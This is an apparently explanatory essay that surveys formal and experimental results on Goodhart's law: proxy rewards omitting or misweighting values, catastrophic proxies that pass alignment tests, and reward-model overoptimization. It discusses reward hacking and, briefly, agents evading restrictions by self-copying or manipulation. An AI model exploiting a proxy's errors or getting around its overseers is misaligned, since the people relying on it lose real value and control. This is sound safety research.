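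The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that every feature uses up resources. A referee made this complaint in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The referee's version of the theorem was roughly that if moving in one direction always makes more score available in the others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can, which is hardly surprising. The theorem also doesn't apply to unmentioned features that help to produce the score. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy enough to work, and will let their health decline only until a further decline would reduce output. So Russell's "often" is a safer description of the real world than the theorem's "every". However, an owner who can replace the workers with machines loses this reason, which suggests that the assumption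 may become more realistic as optimizers become more capable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the unmentioned features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example where it is optimal. Let x and y be two nonnegative features with x + y ≤ 5, let true value V be x + 2y, and let the proxy be y alone. A unit of y uses up as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much to V, so V is highest when y = 5 and x = 0, which is also where the proxy is highest. To conclude that proxy optimization is bad, one therefore also has to assume that it is bad for all the unmentioned features to be at their minimum.

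### Worse than the best, or worse than now

Neth tests candidates for this second premise on another small example. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty. Neither can go below zero, and together they must satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is x + y, where y is beauty. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Each further unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the previous one.

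The best possible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a value of 6.64. The proxy's optimum is (4.25, 0), with a value of 4.25. Maximizing the proxy therefore makes the world worse if it starts at (3, 3), where its value is 6, but slightly better if it starts at (2, 2), where its value is 4.

On one possible route from (3, 3), the optimizer first uses the spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings V to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty, so V falls. It is back to 6 at (4, 2), and gaining the last 0.25 units of happiness removes the remaining 2 units of beauty, which leaves V at 4.25. From (2, 2), the optimizer could also reach (4, 2), but without giving up any beauty, so V would rise from 4 to 6 before falling to 4.25. In both cases, optimization eventually does harm, but the world ends up worse than it began only when it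 starts at (3, 3).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are at least that good is closed and bounded, even when the lower bounds are ignored. Changing the world in one direction forever would therefore eventually violate the cost constraint or make the world worse than the chosen level. They proved that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of true value, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below that level if the lower bounds are low enough.

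In outline, the proof takes the feasible state with the highest U among those where V is at or above the chosen level. If some unmentioned feature can still fall from there, the optimizer can lower it to raise U further. U is then higher than in any feasible state where V is at or above the chosen level, so V must be below that level. In the happiness example, if beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would take it there to gain an extra 0.07 of happiness, and V would be −5.7.

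Compactness can be hard to recognize in practice, so simpler conditions that guarantee it are useful. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, lists the paper's conditions. The costs and benefits of each feature must not depend on the levels of the others, every extra unit must cost at least some fixed amount, and the returns to each feature must diminish toward zero. If the minimum levels are also low enough, using the AI is worse than not using it. Diminishing returns contribute to the harm here, though they are a familiar reason to think that missing the best outcome does little harm. Increasing the features in the proxy eventually adds almost nothing, while each further cut to the others hurts people at least as much as the one before.

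Neth has two objections to Compactness. First, even with this condition, the theorem establishes only that optimization would be ruinous if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. The example satisfies Compactness, yet a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Second, Compactness excludes any V with a floor. If no state is worth less than −100, then the set of feasible states worth at least −100 includes every feasible state, and so is unbounded. But a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth shows that the example goes wrong in much the same way when V has both a floor and a ceiling.

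Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. If so, maximizing the proxy cannot produce any of those states, because it puts every unmentioned feature at its minimum. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximizing the proxy would then make the world worse than it is now.

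Minimal Balance holds in the happiness example wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), because the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25. Both results are right, so the usual claim that optimizing a proxy makes things worse requires Actual Balance, the more demanding condition.

Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining, in which each feature is a party with a claim on the available resources. A fair settlement would hardly leave every unrepresented party with nothing. For Actual Balance, he imagines a university department that counts publications. The department might benefit from accepting slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them. But if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make its research better than it is today. That seems right, although Actual Balance is so close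 to the conclusion it supports that the main difficulty is judging whether the world satisfies it.

### How large the loss is

Neither condition bears directly on P4, which concerns the fraction of achievable value that survives. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the value of the best state minus the value of the proxy's optimum, and the actual proxy loss as the value of the present state minus the value of the proxy's optimum. Minimal Balance guarantees only that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance only that the actual loss is positive. In the example, the ideal loss is 2.40, so the proxy's optimum keeps 64 percent of the best achievable value, a far smaller loss than the one P4 describes.

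Changing the example shows what the size of the loss depends on. In every row of the table, the proxy is still x and anything not mentioned is unchanged.

| Version of the example | V at the start | V at the proxy's optimum | Highest possible V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| Start at (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| Start at (3, 3), beauty can fall to −10 | 6 | −5.7 | 6.64 |
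| Start at (3, 3), limit of 1,025 instead of 20 | 6 | 10 | 18.0 |
| Start at (3, 3), V is x × y instead of x + y | 9 | 0 | 11.0 |

In the fourth row the optimizer has far more resources. Maximizing the proxy still eliminates all the beauty, but it produces so much more happiness that the world ends up better than it was. Actual Balance, which was true of the poorer world, is therefore false here. So if features simply add up, greater power can make it harder to defend the claim that maximizing the proxy leaves the world worse than it is now. The outcome is still not the best one achievable, and the share of achievable value that survives falls toward a half as the resource limit grows.

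The last row changes only how the features combine. When V is the product of happiness and beauty, a world without any beauty is worthless, however happy it is and however many resources it has. Actual Balance then holds from any starting point with some of both features. Yudkowsky's imagined minds, each lacking one component of human value, are meant to be cases like this. The theorem about unmentioned features applies equally to sums and products, so it cannot show that value works like a product. P4 needs a separate argument that at least one feature the proxy omits is indispensable or can fall to something much worse than zero.

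The model also covers only proxies that omit a feature. Neth notes that a proxy might instead include every feature but give them the wrong weights. In the original example, a proxy of 2x + y gives happiness twice its proper weight, but its optimum is about (3.74, 2.74), where the true value is 6.47, or 97 percent of the best possible. Katja Grace's distinction between deleting a component of value and distorting it makes a large difference here, at least when costs rise this steeply.

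### What the long-run results leave open

These theorems all describe where optimization ends, but none shows how quickly it gets there. Neth concedes that no one can say anything about speed without further assumptions about the route, though he thinks it would be foolish to hope that we will all be dead before proxies fail. This matters for P1, which allows the optimizer to stop at a state that scores nearly as high as x. In the example, (4, 2) achieves 94 percent of the highest possible proxy score and 90 percent of the highest possible true value, while (4, 0) has the same proxy score but less than two-thirds of the highest possible true value. The model allows the optimizer to stop at either state, so a near-maximal proxy score does not determine whether the features the proxy omits are preserved.

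The results also assume that one optimizer causes every change. In reality, other people would notice that beauty was disappearing and might try to restore it. Neth thinks the optimizer's limited control could prevent the failure, but that it would be unwise to rely on this. The model includes neither uncertainty nor strategic interaction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the optimizer has to keep every feature the proxy doesn't mention at its initial value, since any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in V. From (3, 3), such an optimizer would raise happiness to 3.58 and stop, reaching 99 percent of the best achievable value. But a NeurIPS referee objected that the world changes by itself. If the proxy doesn't mention the height of a growing tree, the AI would have to keep cutting the tree back. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people replace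 the proxy as conditions change. To choose the replacement, people would have to know which features matter most at the time, and Neth doubts they could, since they adopted a proxy because value was hard to measure.

### Why should divergence lower value and not raise it?

Under P3, U and V diverge in extreme states, but they can diverge in either direction. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. One is that maximizing U raises V by less than maximizing V directly would, which is trivially true. The other is that under strong optimization V rises more slowly than U and eventually falls, which is false for some pairs of U and V.

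His main example is a second goal, V′, which he defines as

V′ = 2U − V

In ordinary states U and V are roughly equal, so V′ is roughly equal to both, and U looks like an equally good proxy for either goal. If strong optimization then takes U from 10 to 20 while V falls from 10 to 5, V′ rises from 10 to 35. For someone who cared about V′, the proxy would have worked much better than expected. A more natural case is a utilitarian who wants to raise average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. Armstrong concludes that if we expect V to fall, we must know something special about human values and the proxies people use for them.

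Several readers thought V′ was a cheat because it is defined using U. If U is gross domestic product and V is human flourishing, then V′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody would adopt as a goal. Armstrong answered that U is easy to define, so V′ is almost as easy to define as V, and complexity therefore can't explain the difference between them.

A commenter gave a more helpful reply, which tried to repair Goodhart's law with an argument much like Carlsmith's reconstruction. Unless there is a good reason for U and V to stay correlated in extreme states, V falls back to its mean, and a correlation in ordinary states is not enough. For GDP and flourishing, we have little evidence beyond past correlation, so we should expect flourishing to fall back to its mean. By contrast, physics ties an object's mass to its number of protons and neutrons, and an optimizer would have to do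 something like create a black hole to separate them. In the utilitarian case, the connection is mathematical, since average welfare cannot be lower than the welfare of the worst-off person. V′ also has a built-in connection to U.

This reply explains the direction of the change only if the present is better than the mean. The mean is low here because most possible states of the world contain nothing anyone values. The present contains homes and friendships because people have spent a long time arranging things to suit themselves. Falling back to the mean would therefore be a disaster, whereas in the flat-hunting case it meant getting an average flat.

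I think the model of unmentioned features gives a better answer, and it doesn't treat extreme states as random draws. Suppose V = x + y and the proxy is x, ignoring the constants needed to make the two match in ordinary states. Then V′ is x − y. Someone with this goal dislikes beauty, so they benefit when the optimizer removes it. V falls because people want more of what the optimizer is using up, and it can fall below the mean because the unmentioned features go to their minimum, not to an average level. Another commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* made a similar point using target shooting. A slightly misaligned rifle still puts the bullet near the bullseye, but forgetting an entire dimension leads to disaster, as when someone aims well but does nothing to stop the bullet from travelling beyond the target range.

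There are exceptions even when people want more of every feature. A third commenter suggested V = x² + y with the proxy x. Returns to x increase, so neglecting y matters relatively less as x grows. Whether divergence lowers V depends on whether the omitted features compete with the proxy for resources and how quickly returns to the proxy's own features diminish. Competition and diminishing returns both seem likely for many of the things people care about, but using a proxy does not guarantee either.

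### When true value gives no single verdict

So far we have assumed that V has a definite value in every state, however strange. One of the NeurIPS referees doubted that a fixed list of numbers with a single score could represent human preferences in general, and this doubt is most serious in extreme states.

Which countries rank as happiest depends on the survey question. Scandinavian countries have come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries have done better on questions about positive emotion, and African countries on questions about meaning. Yet nearly everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family and plenty of free time is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Children learn the word from clear cases like this, where all the ingredients of happiness go together, and these cases do not determine how much each ingredient counts. Two people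 might therefore have slightly different concepts of happiness, agree about almost every comparison they make, and discover the difference only when the ingredients separate.

Moral views may work in the same way. A utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But if an optimizer maximized what each values, it might fill the universe with drugged rats for the utilitarian and endless hymns for the believer, and each person would find the other's result appalling. The same conflict can arise within one person whose idea of goodness draws on several principles that have always agreed in practice. Asking for the value of an extreme state may then be like asking which of the survey questions measures real happiness. People who think moral facts do not depend on anyone's concepts can reply that there is a correct answer, even if nobody knows it.

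If there is no single verdict, the idea of a best state, y, is harder to defend than the claim that x is a disaster. The acid is bad under every reasonable way of extending the concept of health, and a universe of paperclips is bad on every ordinary moral view except those concerned only with preventing suffering. But the best future may be completely different under different extensions, and then "a small fraction of V(y)" has no definite meaning. Minimal Balance has the same difficulty, because it refers to the states with the highest true value. Actual Balance is less affected because, as Neth points out, it needs only an ordering of states, which may be incomplete. People who disagree about the best future can still agree that a world that had lost something they all value would be worse than this one.

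## How accurate a proxy must be before maximizing it is safe

Whether a slightly inaccurate proxy is safe to maximize depends on whether its error is small for every option or only on average. Suppose the builder now works from a score that rates houses out of 100, and V is how good each house would really be for the couple on the same scale. If the score is never more than two points from V, whatever he builds, the couple can safely tell him to maximize it. But if it is off by two points on average across all the houses he could build, maximizing it could get them a house whose V is 0.

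### Errors that are small for every option

A policy is a complete plan for how an agent will act, and its value is the average value of the outcomes it might lead to. Suppose U and V differ by at most ε for every policy available to the agent. Let x be the available policy with the highest U, and y the one with the highest V. Then:

1. V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε, because the score is off by at most ε at x.
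2. U(x) ≥ U(y), because x has the highest score.
3. U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε, because the score is off by at most ε at y.

Together these give

V(x) ≥ V(y) − 2ε

If the couple's score is never more than two points off, the builder's house is at most four points worse than the best one. The loss can reach four points if, for example, the best house is worth 90, another is worth 86, and the score gives both of them 88, because the builder could then choose the worse one. The bound doesn't depend on how hard the builder optimizes or how many options he has, so it holds even if he is superintelligent. If he stops at a score within δ of the highest, the loss is at most 2ε + δ. A proxy this accurate makes P3 false, so the argument for a large loss fails.

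The proof uses only the errors at x and y. A score that never overrates anything by more than ε is therefore fairly safe to maximize, even if it badly underrates most options. The highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best option that the score underrates by no more than ε. Developers could aim for this by giving low scores to everything nobody has checked. But if the best outcome is an unchecked extreme state, the agent will never choose it.

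The guarantee also depends on which policies are available. A score might be within two points of the true value for every house the builder can build today, but far off for the underground houses he learns to build next year. An agent can therefore lose the guarantee by becoming more capable, even if its goal stays the same.

### Errors that are small on average

Suppose the builder can choose among a million houses, and the score is exactly right for all but one. That house is so dangerous that it is worth nothing, but it scores 100 points. The average error is only 0.0001 points, yet if every other house scores below 100, a builder who maximizes the score will build the dangerous one.

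*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N selection can fall short of a good policy when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the answers the base model usually gives. One term of the bound shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. A second term, proportional to ε√N, grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

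They also proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, some cases are as bad as the second part allows. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, then ε√N is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the full range, for 10,000. For example, suppose the reward model is right about everything except one worthless answer that it rates as perfect, and the base model gives that answer once in 10,000 tries. The root-mean-square error is then exactly 0.01, but a sample of 10,000 answers will contain the bad one about 63 percent of the time.

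A better selection method helps only up to a limit, which depends on a quantity C that Huang and colleagues call coverage. For a policy that always gives the same answer, C is one divided by the probability that the base model gives that answer. They proved that no method that relies on the reward model's scores and the base model's probabilities can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ε√C. With the same ε of 0.01, this bound is 0.025 if the base model gives the good answer once in 100 tries, and 0.25 if it does so once in 10,000.

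Huang and colleagues found a method that achieves this limit up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The method uses the same chi-squared penalty as Laidlaw's result. But the guarantee is useful only for doing about as well as good answers that the base model gives reasonably often. If the best outcomes are extreme states that the base distribution almost never produces, C is very large, and a small average error in the proxy does not guarantee that an agent could reach them safely.

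### Learning a score that is accurate everywhere

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows how difficult it can be to turn average accuracy into accuracy everywhere by collecting more data. In an example with a single input variable, a neural network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy function had an average error of 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as big.

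Their theorem concerns learning a target function from its exact values at freely chosen points, given only that the target is a neural network of a certain size. The number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere grows exponentially with the number of inputs and with the depth of the network. For 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error below 1/1,024 everywhere would take more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Achieving a small average error takes far fewer samples, since that number grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

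This is a worst-case result about a very broad class of targets. Berner and colleagues note that a learner that knew the target was a simple polynomial might need only a few samples. Human values may have structure that makes them easier to learn than an arbitrary network, but developers would have to know what that structure was to rely on it.

### A test that a catastrophic proxy can pass

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models developers who settle for a weaker test. They train an agent until its value function, U, resembles human values, V, closely enough to pass, then deploy it to optimize the world.

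They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target U, a starting distribution over states of the world, and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns a new distribution. The rule has to meet four conditions.

- With no power, the distribution stays as it was.
- More power never lowers the expected U.
- As power grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any score below the highest possible one goes to 1.
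- As power grows without limit, the expected U approaches the highest possible score.

The last two are equivalent when U is bounded. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kU), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Another optimizer selects a highest-scoring state whenever k is above zero.

A value function U is η-catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, the expected V ends up no higher than η as k goes to infinity. Here η must be at least the lowest available V and less than the highest. If η is the lowest available V, Cross and colleagues simply call U catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization takes the world to its worst available state.

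The definition is strict because every optimizer has to do this. If a wonderful state and a terrible one tie for the highest U, then U may not count as catastrophic, even though some optimizers would choose the terrible one. The definition is also lenient, since driving the world to the worst available state counts as "catastrophic" even if that state is quite pleasant. P4 therefore also requires that the worst state be worth little compared with the best.

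### Four states of a railway junction

Cross and colleagues illustrate their first set of results with an agent that controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | True value V | Catastrophic proxy U |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
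| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three states out of four. If all four are equally likely at the start, the expected V is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimizer with k = 10 makes a crash 70 percent likely, which lowers the expected V to 0.26. With k = 50, a crash is more than 99 percent likely. If the optimizer had optimized V itself, k = 10 would have raised the expected V to 0.87.

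In the general version of this model, the world has a finite number of states, both functions give values from 0 to 1, and the test allows U and V to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose V is not the same everywhere and is below 1 in every state. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β allows at least one disagreement. As in the railway example, the proxy can match V everywhere except in the worst state and give that state a score of 1, so that maximizing the proxy selects it. The test therefore guarantees safety only if it requires U and V to be identical. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so the test would have to exclude an error rate of one in 1,024, and each additional switch doubles the number of settings.

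If some states are perfect, the test can be looser. When V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

Suppose 20 of 100 states are perfect. No score can exceed 1, so the worst state can't outscore a perfect state that keeps its correct score of 1. A catastrophic proxy must therefore score all 20 perfect states too low and the worst state too high, which means misscoring 21 states. This seems to support people who think a future can be good in many different ways.

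However, this protection requires the 20 states to be exactly perfect. If they were worth 0.99, one disagreement would again be enough for a catastrophe. Even with 20 perfect states, a single disagreement could tie a worthless state with them for the top rank, and the outcome would then depend on which optimizer the agent uses.

### Continuous worlds

The second model is closer to the physical world. A state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The proxy U and the true value V are both continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1. U passes the test if, for a state sampled from a probability density, the probability that U differs from V by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that for every such V, and for all α and β strictly between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

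They construct U by first lowering V's highest values and raising its lowest values slightly, within the tolerance. U has to reach both ends of the scale, so they then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at one of the worst states, giving that state the highest score, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else. If the spikes are thin enough, the researchers' samples will rarely hit them.

Perfect states give no protection here, no matter how many there are, because the trimming lowers them all at once by amounts too small for the test to count. So the more hopeful result about finite worlds depends on counting every disagreement, however small.

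If β were zero and the samples could come from any region, continuity would keep U within α of V everywhere, so maximizing U would lose at most 2α, as in the 2ε bound. But for any positive β, however small, the agent could lose everything. In a companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), Cross acknowledges that testing the largest error excludes the worst proxies. But he doubts that anyone could guarantee that a proxy would pass, since a change in one tiny region can greatly alter the largest error.

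One way to exclude spikes is to make the reasonable assumption that U and V are smooth. Suppose neither can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. If they differ by 0.25 at some state, they must then differ by more than 0.05 at every state within a distance of 0.01. In a world with one dimension, those states make up at least 1 percent of the total, so a modest number of random samples would probably include one. With 100 dimensions, they could make up less than one part in 10^200, and nobody could sample enough states to use the guarantee.

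### Caring about the right things in the wrong proportions

The third model builds on one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the attributes people care about. Cross and colleagues use a proxy that includes all of them. The true value V and the proxy U are both continuous functions of these attributes and rise with each one. They call U a tradeoff proxy because it can differ from V in how it trades one attribute against another.

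They prove that if the set of feasible attribute combinations is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some combination on the Pareto frontier has a V of η or less. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible combinations, or limits of them, where increasing any attribute requires reducing another. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Some proxies that reward both would still lead the AI to spend the whole budget on serving as many meals as possible, leaving customers with no satisfaction at all.

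A total catastrophe, where V falls to its lowest feasible level, is possible for some V and U exactly when the feasible set contains a combination that cannot be compared with any other, meaning that every alternative is higher on one attribute and lower on another. Cross and colleagues consider such a combination possible but not very natural. It cannot exist if the world could have less of everything.

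The theorem also implies a limit on the damage, because maximizing a tradeoff proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier. In the earlier example where V is happiness plus beauty, the two worst points on the frontier are the one with no happiness and the one with no beauty, so maximizing any proxy that increases with both features keeps at least 64 percent of the achievable value. If V were happiness times beauty, those two points would have zero value, and maximizing a tradeoff proxy could lose all of the achievable value.

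U passes this test if it rises with each attribute, no matter how wrong its proportions are. When V is the sum of the attributes, maximizing a proxy that gives happiness five times its proper weight still achieves 87 percent of the possible value. The agent gives up beauty completely only when the proxy gives happiness 19 times its proper weight, an error too large to call slight.

Small errors in a proxy's weights can completely change which state an agent chooses while barely reducing true value. Suppose x and y are nonnegative and x + y ≤ 5, with true value V = 1.01x + y and proxy U = x + 1.01y. V is highest at x = 5, y = 0, but an agent maximizing U chooses x = 0, y = 5. This lowers V only from 5.05 to 5, and U would fall by the same amount if the agent maximized V instead. The two functions never differ by more than 0.05 here, so the 2ε bound limits the loss to 0.1.

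### Whether training would find such a proxy

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies can pass certain tests, but acknowledge that this doesn't show training is likely to produce such a proxy. They consider the spiked proxy unnatural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a demanding test would be well aligned.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Machine-learning methods tend to favour simple functions, so an obvious choice is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that a short computer program can compute. In a follow-up, *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, Cross points out that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone can design a language in which the shortest programs all produce one particular proxy, catastrophic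 or harmless, and so make the probability of catastrophe as close to 1 or 0 as they like. One would therefore have to know what counts as simple for a particular kind of network, not just that training favours simplicity. A reader of the post also questioned whether a simplicity prior is appropriate, since a value function learned from a huge amount of data might be about as complex as the data.

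In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace guesses that values learned by a machine would be much less destructive than ones somebody tried to write down. Someone writing down human values might forget to include consciousness, just as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect idea of a face usually looks very much like a face. This is a good reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's imagined minds are typical of what training produces. But the system's accuracy on average doesn't guarantee accuracy at the extreme. An agent that maximized the system's score for faces would look for the highest-scoring image, which could be one of the rare ones that don't look like a face.

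The exceptions needn't be as contrived as the spike in the proof. If a learned score badly overrates one state in a billion, and an agent can choose among far more than a billion states, many will be overrated and the maximizer will probably choose one of them. If the errors are unrelated to V, the chosen state will probably be an arbitrary one rather than the worst in the world. An arbitrary state is bad if most possible states are worthless, as in Carlsmith's reconstruction of the extremal argument, but harmless if nearly all the states the agent can reach are decent. The existence theorems don't establish how learned errors are distributed, so this has to be studied by experiment.

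### How much optimization is too much

The definition of a catastrophic proxy refers to what happens as optimizing power goes to infinity, and a real agent's power is finite. It is easy to confuse two claims about this:

- For every wrong goal, there is some amount of optimization that makes it dangerous.
- There is some amount of optimization that makes every wrong goal dangerous.

The second claim is much stronger, because one threshold has to work for all goals. Under the first claim, each goal could have its own threshold, and the thresholds could rise without limit as goals improve.

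In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate a version of the first claim, which they call the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law. It is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true, and they distinguish it from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization is harmful and how this depends on the goal. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of a related series of posts, adds that someone can accept the weak version but still doubt that AI is dangerous, because they don't expect any real system to optimize hard enough.

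A larger version of the railway example shows why the order matters. Suppose a million ordinary states have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy scores them all correctly. One more state is worthless, but the proxy gives it a score of 1. All the states are equally likely at the start, and the agent is a Boltzmann optimizer.

| Optimizing power k | Probability of the worthless state | Expected V |
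|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a million | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Optimizing this proxy is almost as good as optimizing V until k reaches about 50. The worthless state becomes more likely than all the others combined when k reaches about 94, or about 223 if there were a trillion ordinary states. Adding more ordinary states can raise this threshold without limit, as can making the spike thinner in a continuous world. So for this optimizer, the first claim is true of every proxy in the family, but no single amount of optimization is dangerous for all of them.

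Accuracy therefore provides some safety even when it guarantees nothing in the limit. People who knew roughly where the threshold was could stop before it, or correct the proxy and continue. But waiting for signs of trouble looks risky. In the table, the world at k = 50 is nearly as good as it can be and the worthless state hardly ever occurs, but at twice that power the worthless state is the most likely outcome.

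How much a more accurate proxy improves safety depends on how the agent searches. An agent that draws states at random needs about a million draws to have a good chance of finding a one-in-a-million error, and about a trillion to find a one-in-a-trillion error. An agent that can work out directly which state scores highest will find either error immediately, so making the error rarer doesn't delay the disaster.

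These models are also too simple to settle whether the result would be extinction. Kovarik and colleagues list properties that a model needs to test a standard argument that it would be. For example, the agent must be able to dismantle almost anything in its environment, some outcomes must represent human extinction, and concepts such as "harm" cannot be basic labels attached to actions. The model should also include at least one way an agent might get around restrictions, such as copying itself or manipulating others. Cross and colleagues built their models for a different purpose, and their agent acts from outside the world on the probabilities of its states. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model with all the necessary properties would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. If they are right, the lack of a proof that extreme optimization causes extinction is only weak evidence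 that it doesn't.

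## What happens when trained models are optimized against an imperfect score

Researchers can learn what kinds of errors training produces by optimizing a learned proxy and watching what happens to V. People can compare answers, but tracking V through a whole optimization run would take more comparisons than most researchers can collect. The standard experiment therefore uses a large reward model in place of people and treats its score as V. This "gold" model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels. The smaller model's score is the proxy, U. They then optimize a language model for U and check the gold score along the way, without using it in training.

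### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started this line of experiments with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized versions of GPT-3 either by reinforcement learning, which changes the model, or by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

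Both methods move the answers away from what the starting model usually writes. Gao and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0 for a single answer, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, and R is the average gold score minus the starting model's, these curves fit the results:

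- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β), so a smaller β makes the peak higher and later. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gold score is back to the starting model's. If the gold score peaked when choosing from 20 answers, then by the formula choosing from nearly 10,000 would be no better than taking the first answer.

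Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure across methods. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

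Normally distributed errors independent of V could not cause this fall. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues note that the β term implies an unlimited loss as optimization continues, but they tested the formula only over a limited range. If answers have a maximum length, a language model can write only finitely many of them, so best-of-n cannot lower the gold score forever.

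### Why true value can rise before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the same pattern in decision problems small enough to solve exactly, such as grids that an agent must cross. They drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed in more and more of the other to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly right to nearly unrelated. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments.

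That percentage includes drops of any size and depends on the mix of proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. But it shows that true value can start to fall even when the proxy is a simple formula and the agent acts only in a small, fully described world.

They explain this geometrically, representing an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. An optimizer that improves the proxy as fast as possible moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves along it.

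In a simplified case with two coordinates, a robot has ten hours a day to spend on x hours of cleaning and y hours of repairs. The true value is V = x + 2y, and the proxy is U = 2x + y. If the robot starts out idle, the fastest way to raise U is to add two hours of cleaning for every hour of repairs. V also rises, reaching 13.3 when all ten hours are used. After that, the robot can raise U only by replacing repairs with cleaning, so V falls, reaching 10 when the robot does nothing but clean.

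With a better proxy, U = 4x + 5y, the robot also fills its day, at which point V is 15.6. This proxy gives repairs more weight than cleaning, so the robot then replaces cleaning with repairs, and V rises to its maximum of 20. Optimizing either proxy raises V until the day is full. After that, whether V keeps rising depends on which activity the proxy favours.

Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. If developers know that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is at most θ, they should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times what it would be moving straight in the proxy's direction. Above that rate, no reward function within θ of the proxy can be falling.

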